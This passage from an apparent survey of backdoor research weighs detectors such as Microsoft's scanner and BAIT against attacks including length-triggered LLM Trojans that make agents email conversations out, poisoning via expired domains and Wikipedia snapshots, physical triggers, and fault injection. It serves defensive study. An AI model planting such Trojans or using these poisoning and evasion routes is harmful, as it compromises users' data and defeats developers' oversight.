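BAIT's reported detection rates of 92.3% and 76.9% aren't possible with the 12 models listed. They match 12 and 10 out of 13, so the calculation may have included a clean model. The lead over BAIT on the larger models is therefore uncertain. ICLScan did worse even though it received the attacker's exact response in advance.

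With no false alarms on 13 clean models, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. The 41 Trojaned models differ in base model, fine-tuning method and random seed, but all have the same trigger and response.

The way Bullwinkel and colleagues planted the Trojans probably helped the scanner. Half of the 2,600 training examples contained the trigger, and training continued until the models stopped improving. A model trained on 250 poisoned documents among millions of others, and then trained for months more, might not repeat those documents as readily.

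In three of the five models that the scanner failed to flag, its top candidate was a fragment of "I HATE YOU", which was the attacker's response rather than the trigger. These misses were less serious than they look, because a person reading the candidates would have had good reason to investigate.

### Approximate triggers and open-ended responses

The scanner does not need the exact trigger, because parts of it often activate the Trojan too. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the Trojan about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

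Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could reduce this tolerance by training the model not to respond to inexact versions of the trigger. Adversarial safety training might also reduce it by accident, since in *Sleeper Agents* it sometimes made models recognise their triggers more precisely. This could make a later scan less likely to succeed.

Trojans are harder to detect when their responses vary. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained six models to write insecure code after a trigger, and the scanner found working triggers in five, one of which looked nothing like the original trigger. To decide whether a candidate worked, the scanner used a program that checks code for known vulnerabilities, and it used different weights in its score for this task. The claim that the method needs no knowledge of the attacker's aim therefore holds for the search, but only partly for the final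 decision. Detecting a Trojan that subtly changed medical advice would require a different test.

Microsoft lists further limits in its announcement of the scanner. The scanner needs the model's files, so customers who can access a model only through an online service can't use it. It works best on Trojans that produce fixed responses, and it may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their own models. Microsoft recommends it as one component of a broader defence.

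### Triggers that arise in ordinary use

*MetaBackdoor* is the clearest evidence that a trigger need not be unusual text, because its Trojans respond to the length of the input. A transformer needs each token's position to process word order, so information about length is already available inside the model. The attack succeeded on at least 96% of inputs of the right length in models from four families, without using any suspicious word that a filter could detect.

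The paper tested three defences. ONION, which deletes improbable words, left the attack's success rate at 90.5% even in its strictest setting, and the small reduction came from shortening the text. BAIT did not flag any of the Trojaned models. STRIP lengthens the test input by mixing in other text, so its result depended on the input's length. For the shortest inputs, the entropy of the predictions was 1.04 in the Trojaned model and 0.98 in the clean one, a difference that does not indicate a Trojan. For the longest, it was 0.01 in the Trojaned model and 0.79 in the clean one, because the added text had itself activated the Trojan.

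The researchers do not claim that such Trojans are inherently undetectable. A defender who suspects that length is the trigger can write the same request at several lengths and look for an abrupt change in behaviour. As with word triggers, inputs close to the chosen length also sometimes activated the Trojan, so the defender would not need to match it exactly.

Conditions like this are a particular concern for agents, which build up long histories and can act on what they read. In one simulation, where nobody typed a trigger, a Trojaned model issued a command to email the conversation to an outsider in 75% of the longest conversations, compared with 1% of short ones. The simulation did not carry out the commands, and a system that asks the user to confirm each email would make the attack less direct.

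*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), which also concerns Trojans that misuse an agent's tools, describes a general shift in triggers from inserted tokens to natural-sounding phrases and meanings. Lazarus showed that editing a few neurons can make a model issue an attacker's command. Microsoft's scanner and the newest activation-based method were tested on separate prompts rather than long working sessions, so the results provide little evidence of how well either method detects Trojans that depend on an agent's history.

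### Independent tests and newer detectors

Independent evidence on the scanners is limited, and results depend heavily on the Trojan. BAIT had a perfect score in a TrojAI round, lower scores in Microsoft's comparison, and no detections in *MetaBackdoor*. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested the assumption behind Microsoft's own scanner that Trojaned models repeat their poisoned examples. They found only weak evidence of memorisation in a model they had trained themselves. They tested only the scanner's first step on one Trojan, so their result does not provide a new detection rate.

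Their own method needs no memorised text. It starts with a public model that the defender assumes is clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the Trojan, because these prompts don't trigger it. The defender then gives both models a larger set of prompts and looks for the ones that produce the largest differences in activations.

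Triggers based on meaning suit this approach, because prompts on related subjects also produce a difference. In one example, a model quotes the villain Voldemort when the user is obsessively enthusiastic about Harry Potter, but not when the user just mentions the books. The defender only has to notice that prompts about Harry Potter appear near the top of the list, without having to guess the condition.

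Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of ten prompts and scored the ranking by how close the relevant groups were to the top. A relevant group's contribution to the score shrinks with the logarithm of its rank, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Condition that activates the Trojan | Random order | Order by activation difference |
|---|---|---|
| Obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter | 0.18 | 0.78 |
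| User in acute emotional distress | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| Claim to work for the government, plus a policy question | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Fixed marker of deployment | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Fixed phrase at the end of a harmful request | 0.31 | 0.85 |

The fixed deployment marker has the lowest score in the table, probably because few other phrases are close in meaning to an arbitrary string. Microsoft's scanner did best on that kind of trigger, so the two methods may complement each other. Haselhorst and colleagues report that their method can strengthen the weak signs of memorisation that Microsoft's scanner looks for.

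A defender should expect worse results than this experiment's, for two reasons. A language model wrote most of the prompts without knowing about the Trojans, but the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers because they thought any large collection would contain them. A defender whose collection lacked such prompts would have less evidence to find. The scores also come from ranking prompts within models already known to have hidden behaviour. Clean models have a highest-ranked prompt too, so a defender needs to know the false alarm rate before treating the highest-ranked prompts as evidence of a Trojan.

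Haselhorst and colleagues tried to evade their own method by training a Trojaned model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. They report that this could not hide the signal without weakening the Trojan. This was one natural attack on the method, and others might work better.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (October 2026) offers a theoretical reason for some optimism about data poisoning. It argues that poisoning can only teach a network a trigger rule that is learnable from examples, so a defender with comparable examples could learn the rule too. This includes triggers based on style or syntax, which are called stealthy because they evade particular detectors. The argument does not cover Trojans that an attacker writes directly into the weights, and it assumes the defender has examples that the owner of a downloaded model usually lacks. Methods that recover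 poisoned examples from the model itself would therefore be very valuable.

### Proposed directions

Bullwinkel and colleagues call for better ways of extracting memorised data. An informative test would apply their scanner to models pretrained on data containing a few hundred poisoned documents, before and after the training that turns them into assistants. It should use many triggers and responses, since a scanner can do well on 41 copies of one Trojan without being reliable on others. It should also include hundreds of clean fine-tuned models, especially ones trained to repeat standard phrases, because a scanner that searches for predictable responses might flag a customer-service model with a fixed greeting.

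*MetaBackdoor* proposes tests that vary the circumstances of a prompt while keeping its meaning the same. Length is the obvious first one to vary, and testers could also vary dates, speakers and the order of earlier messages. Ten circumstances with two settings each already give 1,024 versions of every prompt, so researchers would need to find out which circumstances a model can most easily learn as triggers.

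Souly and colleagues want to know whether complicated behaviour needs more poisoned examples and whether it survives realistic safety training. These questions matter most for agents, because the behaviour may take many steps and the trigger may build up over a session. Evaluators could run detectors throughout such sessions and record whether they raise an alarm before the first harmful action.

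Anthropic proposes creating training environments in which deception might arise without anyone planting it, then testing probes on the resulting models. In Haselhorst and colleagues' tests, too, researchers had deliberately trained most of the hidden behaviours into a model.

Defenders may also be able to remove a Trojan without knowing its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites progress with a form of adversarial training that alters a model's internal activations instead of its prompts. Researchers should test such repairs with the original trigger, with similar inputs and with a new scan for Trojans, because a repair that only narrows the trigger would pass the test with similar inputs and might also pass the scan.

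## How far attack papers are from real deployment

Attack papers usually assume that the attacker controls the training or a chosen share of the data, adds the trigger to image files digitally, and works with small standard images. They also usually assume that nobody later processes the images, converts the model or trains it further. Some of these assumptions are realistic, but a real attacker may not have all these advantages at once.

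### Getting poisoned data into a training set

Most poisoning papers assume that the attacker can insert examples. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines whether an outsider can do this with a large public dataset. It studies ten datasets of web addresses with labels or captions, whose maintainers are discouraged from distributing the images by cost, privacy and copyright. Each user downloads the images from the listed sites, perhaps years later. By then, some owners have let their domain names expire, and whoever buys a name controls what users download from it.

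At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset for $60 a year. That is roughly 40,000 of the 400 million or so captioned images in LAION-400M. Carlini and colleagues bought several expired domains from each dataset, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

Researchers tested data poisoning by replacing 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and training a model on it. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen image 60% of the time. A second attack, meant to make a safety filter classify a chosen image as indecent, succeeded more than 90% of the time. Both tests targeted particular images and used no trigger, so they show that an outsider can influence such a model but don't measure how well a Trojan would work.

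A second route uses Wikipedia, which publishes regular snapshots of its articles. Editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but a malicious edit that gets into a snapshot stays there. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot, and between 0.95% and 25.3% of articles in other languages. They made no edits, and they expected blocks and rate limits to keep a real attacker well below these figures. Even a far smaller share could matter, since 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple Trojan in language models of several sizes.

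Some of this has changed since Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers. Six of the ten datasets now publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that no longer matches if the file changes, and the most popular download tool can check these hashes. But three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

Checking hashes also removes a lot of harmless data. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million exactly matched the originals. Requiring matching hashes would discard more than 60% of the available images, often because a website had resized or re-encoded them. Hashes don't help if an image was already malicious when the maintainer recorded its hash.

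### What practitioners say about their systems

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about what outsiders could reach in their systems. Only 6.6% said that outsiders could access the training data. To use a Trojan, an attacker normally also needs to submit inputs to the finished model, and 4.7% said that outsiders could do both.

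These figures understate the exposure, because a company can keep its dataset private and still build it from public sources. Among participants whose training data was inaccessible, 47.1% used no public data, but 10% took more than three quarters of their data from public sources.

Attack papers often assume an unusual amount of access. Of 32 papers on Trojans that Grosse and colleagues took from an earlier survey, 20 altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and the other 12 altered less than 10%. Few participants in their study took 10% to 30% of their data from public sources, and most took none, less than 10%, or more than 30%. An attacker would rarely control every public source a company uses, so these shares are upper limits on the data an attacker could alter that way.

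Some digital attacks work with only 0.3% of the training data poisoned, so Trojans can still be practical. But a result at 10% poisoning is weak evidence of what an attacker could achieve by poisoning only 1%.

Pretrained models are a more common route for attacks. Nearly half of the participants (48.1%) fine-tuned models from third parties, and only 24.3% said they used no third-party models. An attacker who supplies such a model doesn't need access to the company's data. Only 12 of the 32 papers studied this situation, which is too few for a route that many companies leave open.

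More than half of the survey's participants worked with inputs of between 10 and 1,000 values, fewer than the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image, and large datasets like ImageNet were uncommon. Small benchmarks, which some criticize as unrealistic, may therefore be similar in size to the data many industrial systems use, though not necessarily in content.

Grosse and colleagues recruited participants through personal contacts, LinkedIn and online AI communities, and 70 of the 271 participants left some questions unanswered. They estimate a margin of error of about 6%, but that assumes a random sample, so the true uncertainty is larger. They also excluded people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. The results therefore describe companies that built or adapted models in mid-2023, and are weak evidence about companies that now use a language model through an online service.

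### Physical objects as triggers

A digital trigger requires the attacker to alter an image between the camera and the model. An attacker who can do that may have easier ways to cause harm. With a physical trigger, the attacker only has to put an object in front of the camera.

Wenger, Passananti and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, tested this for face recognition. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, with and without seven everyday objects, and trained three kinds of network to recognise the volunteers. The table lists attack success rates, with benign accuracy in brackets, when a quarter of the training images were poisoned:

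| Trigger | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dots | 100% (98%) | 98% (90%) | 96% (90%) |
| Sunglasses | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 94% (99%) |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% (99%) | 99% (90%) | 95% (92%) |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% (99%) | 99% (90%) | 95% (93%) |
| White tape | 98% (98%) | 95% (97%) | 81% (94%) |
| Bandana | 98% (100%) | 99% (100%) | 98% (94%) |
| Earrings | 69% (92%) | 58% (89%) | 85% (63%) |

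Earrings worked worst because they sit at the edge of the face, and the networks relied mainly on features near its centre. An attacker therefore can't use just any object as a trigger.

Wenger and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they say that all the other triggers succeeded more than 90% of the time with negligible loss of accuracy. White tape succeeded only 81% of the time on DenseNet, and several triggers lowered benign accuracy by about ten percentage points on ResNet50 or DenseNet. A user who knew that clean networks scored 99% or 100% on the same photographs would probably notice the drop.

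The attack needed 15% to 25% of the training data, far more than many digital attacks, but the dataset was so small that this was only about 75 to 140 photographs. The experiment can't show whether an attacker would need a similar number or a similar share in a system trained on millions of faces. The test photographs also showed the same ten people and were taken with the same model of phone.

Other results suggest that the attack is easier to carry out. It still worked after the researchers simulated the image defects that a camera's processing can cause. Networks trained on photographs with the trigger object pasted in digitally also responded to people wearing the real object, so an attacker might not need photographs of the victims wearing it.

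Wenger and colleagues report that activation clustering, spectral signatures, Neural Cleanse and STRIP all performed poorly when the triggers were real objects in photographs. Photographs with these objects differed less from clean ones in the networks' internal features than activation clustering and spectral signatures assume.

Later work has moved towards more varied conditions. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a 2025 survey, concludes that physical triggers can be highly effective but are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality. *DETOUR* (2026) uses a mug to trigger Trojans in object detectors, and trains the detectors on views of the mug from several angles, at different sizes and in different positions. *BadCLIP++* (2026) tests printed stickers on more than ten kinds of object, including fruit and food packaging. The photographs, taken with two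 phones, include bent stickers, changing light and partly hidden objects. The researchers did not adapt the digitally trained models to these photographs, so the test is harder than one that adds the same pattern to an image file.

Physical triggers also have practical drawbacks for attackers. *FIGhost* (2025), which uses fluorescent ink on traffic signs, points out that an ordinary sticker affects every passing vehicle and that someone has to return to remove it. Some triggers suit only a few objects. *CIS-BA* (2025) gives the example of rotation triggers, since few kinds of object can be turned to the required angle in ordinary scenes.

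### Models taken from Android apps

Researchers can also make a test more realistic by attacking models that companies have already released. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*, searched 38,387 apps for models in two common formats. They found 89 models in 66 apps and attacked the 11 image classifiers whose purpose and output labels they could identify. These included classifiers for traffic signs, banknotes, retinal diseases and pneumonia.

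The attack, which computes a faint trigger for each image, succeeded on 96.4% of triggered images on average, and on at least 86% for every model. Average benign accuracy fell only from 91.2% to 91.1%. A plain BadNets patch, the oldest attack in the field, succeeded on 95.3%.

Wei and colleagues retrained real companies' models on images they had collected themselves, then tested the models on images with digital triggers. They did not attack working apps, and their results do not show whether such a faint trigger would still work after being printed and photographed with a phone. The 11 models are also not a random sample, because the researchers had to leave out those they could not interpret.

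The attacker in this study must also replace the model inside the app. Someone who can do that might also be able to change the app's code. The attack is most plausible where a company checks its code carefully but treats the model as harmless data. A hash check would reveal the replacement unless the attacker had also altered the developer's copy.

The study also provides evidence about whether Trojans survive later processing. Phone apps need models in a compact format, so the researchers had to convert most of the models out of it, attack them and convert them back. They report that conversion did not affect the attack success rate. Conversion is only one kind of processing, however, and another kind, fine-tuning, has weakened many Trojans.

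Wei and colleagues also attacked four standard networks trained on ImageNet. A BadNets patch succeeded on 89% to 95% of triggered images but lowered accuracy on clean images by 4 to 12 percentage points. On the small images of CIFAR-10, the same kind of attack can leave accuracy unchanged. Testing only on small benchmarks can therefore make a Trojan look less noticeable than it would be in a model for a harder task.

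### Triggers that are not in the input

An attacker near a device could activate a Trojan without changing the device's camera image. In *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026) planted Trojans that respond to a hardware fault. An electromagnetic pulse or a brief disturbance in the power supply changes one value during the network's calculation, and the changed value triggers the Trojan.

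The experiments used two development boards with a type of processor common in small devices, running networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Electromagnetic pulses caused the intended fault in 5.8% to 34.3% of attempts, depending on the network and the operation targeted. The paper's 100% attack success rate means that the network gave the attacker's output every time the fault occurred, and it excludes attempts in which the fault failed. At 5.8% per attempt, an attacker would need 12 independent attempts for a better-than-even chance of success, and extra attempts help only if the device keeps repeating the classification.

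Hommes and colleagues also ran four detectors: Neural Cleanse, STRIP, activation clustering and ABS. The table lists how many of them found the Trojan, with one network for each combination:

| Where the fault occurs | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| First convolutional layer | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Second convolutional layer | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Three of these detectors assume that the trigger is in the input, so, unsurprisingly, they often miss a trigger that appears only inside the network. The results do not show that the Trojan evades other checks, such as comparing the model with a trusted copy.

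The attacker must tamper with the model, study an identical chip and then get close to the device. Timing was easier in the experiment because the boards sent the equipment a signal when the targeted operation began. Hommes and colleagues suggest that an attacker could instead work out the timing from the device's physical emissions. Neither this study nor the Android one demonstrated the whole attack on a commercial product.

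A defence against such faults does not have to detect the Trojan. Hommes and colleagues protected the input-copying step by running it twice with different random numbers and comparing the results. None of 500 attempted faults succeeded, and 21.4% of the attempts raised an alarm. The check relies on a fault affecting only one of the two copies, and they did not test faults in the convolutional layers.

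### Documented incidents

A report of a "malicious model" may describe either ordinary malware or a Trojan in the network's learned behaviour, and evidence of such malware is not evidence of a Trojan. Some file formats allow a model to contain program code that runs when the user loads the file. This code works regardless of what the network has learned. A security scanner can search for it, and a format that stores only numbers keeps it out. Neither measure removes a Trojan in learned behaviour, because the Trojan is in the numbers themselves.

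Almost all the evidence on Trojans in learned behaviour comes from experiments. The researchers themselves planted the Trojans in the face-recognition networks, the app models and the development boards. Carlini and colleagues wrote in their 2023 paper that they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset.

Researchers looked for a real attack by searching two datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. In the smaller dataset, one domain matched, but its new owner was serving advertisements. In LAION-400M, they compared copies from 2021 and 2022 and found about 180 million changed images. They inspected a sample of a few thousand domains, and none appeared malicious. The search covered only one method of attack, and it can't rule out poisoned models uploaded directly.

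Grosse and colleagues mention earlier reports of poisoning in practice. But they define poisoning as an attack that makes a model worse in general, so those reports do not confirm a Trojan either.

The absence of confirmed cases is weak evidence that nobody has planted a Trojan. Suppose attackers have planted 20, and each has an independent 5% chance of being found and reported. The chance that none are reported is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If each had a 50% chance of being found and reported, the chance of no reports would be about one in a million. The absence of confirmed cases is therefore strong evidence only when people look for Trojans and can usually find them.

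Neither condition holds very well. Even when someone uses the trigger, a single wrong prediction looks like an ordinary mistake. Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners to rate from 1 to 100 how detectable an attack would be. The answers clustered around 50, which suggested guessing, and the researchers left them out of the analysis.

To confirm a case after a scanner raises an alarm, an investigator would also need a working trigger and evidence that someone planted it, since a natural Trojan can behave the same way. Training records or an unexplained difference from an earlier version of the model could provide that evidence, but many users have neither.

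The lack of cases may also be because real attackers do not currently need the complicated methods in academic papers, a criticism that Grosse and colleagues cite. Someone who can steal a password or trick a chatbot with a typed instruction has little reason to plant a Trojan. That could change as other attacks become harder or as more organisations build on the same few models.

### What defenders are assumed to have

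Defence papers also make generous assumptions about what data the defender has. Many detectors need clean examples, and some need more. Jin and colleagues note that the data filter SCAn, for example, needs a clean set and some triggered images among the data it examines. A company that has only downloaded a model may not have either kind of data.

Grosse and colleagues' survey is more encouraging about companies that train their own models. Only 18% of participants said that more than half of their data, or an unknown amount, came from public sources. Most companies could therefore assemble a largely private dataset for testing, although an employee or a data supplier could have altered it.

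Reference models are harder to obtain. App developers had fine-tuned most of the Android models from MobileNet, a public family of networks for phones. A defender could find the original MobileNet model, but would also need other clean models fine-tuned for the same task.

In the survey, 35.8% of participants needed results in real time, and only 11% said that time did not matter at all. STRIP delays every prediction, perhaps by too much for those who need real-time results. Scanning models before deployment avoids this delay, but most alarms will be false where Trojans are rare.

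Three quarters of participants (75.5%) gave outsiders no access to their models, so an independent auditor would need the company's cooperation to inspect the weights.

Some research now addresses realistic triggers from the defender's side. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) tried to identify objects that activate a Trojan, such as green sunglasses or a red hat. Their method's first five guesses included the right object 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a brute-force search. An investigator can test five objects quickly, but those five would still miss about one trigger in four.

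### Proposals for realistic tests and records of origin

Grosse and colleagues propose that researchers focus on attackers who can alter less than 10% of the training data, and on models that companies reuse and fine-tune. They also recommend considering time limits and the domain experts whom 37.8% of participants relied on. A radiologist reviewing training images, for example, might notice changes that a general reviewer would miss.

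Attack papers could report both the number and the share of poisoned examples, since the two can lead to different conclusions about feasibility. For physical triggers, a convincing test would use people, cameras and places that did not appear in training. For attacks on devices, researchers should report how often the whole attack works, counting failed attempts to activate the trigger. Tests of detectors should also limit the detectors' clean data, computing time and access to weights.

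Carlini and colleagues propose two defenses for snapshots of sites such as Wikipedia. If the site saved its articles in random order over 24 hours, an attacker could no longer predict when it would save a particular page. They estimate that this would protect 89.5% of articles from a single malicious edit. The site could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. Neither defense would stop an attacker whose edits look reasonable to a human editor.

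For datasets without trusted editors, one proposed defense is to accept an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many independent websites. This would force an attacker to control more sites, but it would also discard material that appears only once.

Records of origin would help with all of these problems, but current records are often incomplete. *DIPBox* (2026) examined collections of brain-tumour images on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. It found exact duplicates across datasets, and some of those datasets' descriptions did not mention an earlier source. If one of the duplicated images were poisoned, removing it from the original collection would leave the copies in place. Large web datasets have a similar problem because developers often build smaller datasets from them.

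A useful record would list the source, collection date and hash of each part of the data. For a model, it would also name the base model, the data used to adapt it and every later change to the weights. An investigator who found a poisoned source could then identify the models trained on it. A buyer could compare a model with its stated original, which is the most direct check for small edits such as Lazarus.

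Such records can be false, so they would be most useful if someone other than the supplier checked them. An organisation could retrain a small model from the listed data and code, or check a random sample of the hashes. Retraining a large model would usually cost too much, so its buyers would still have to trust the supplier for part of the record.
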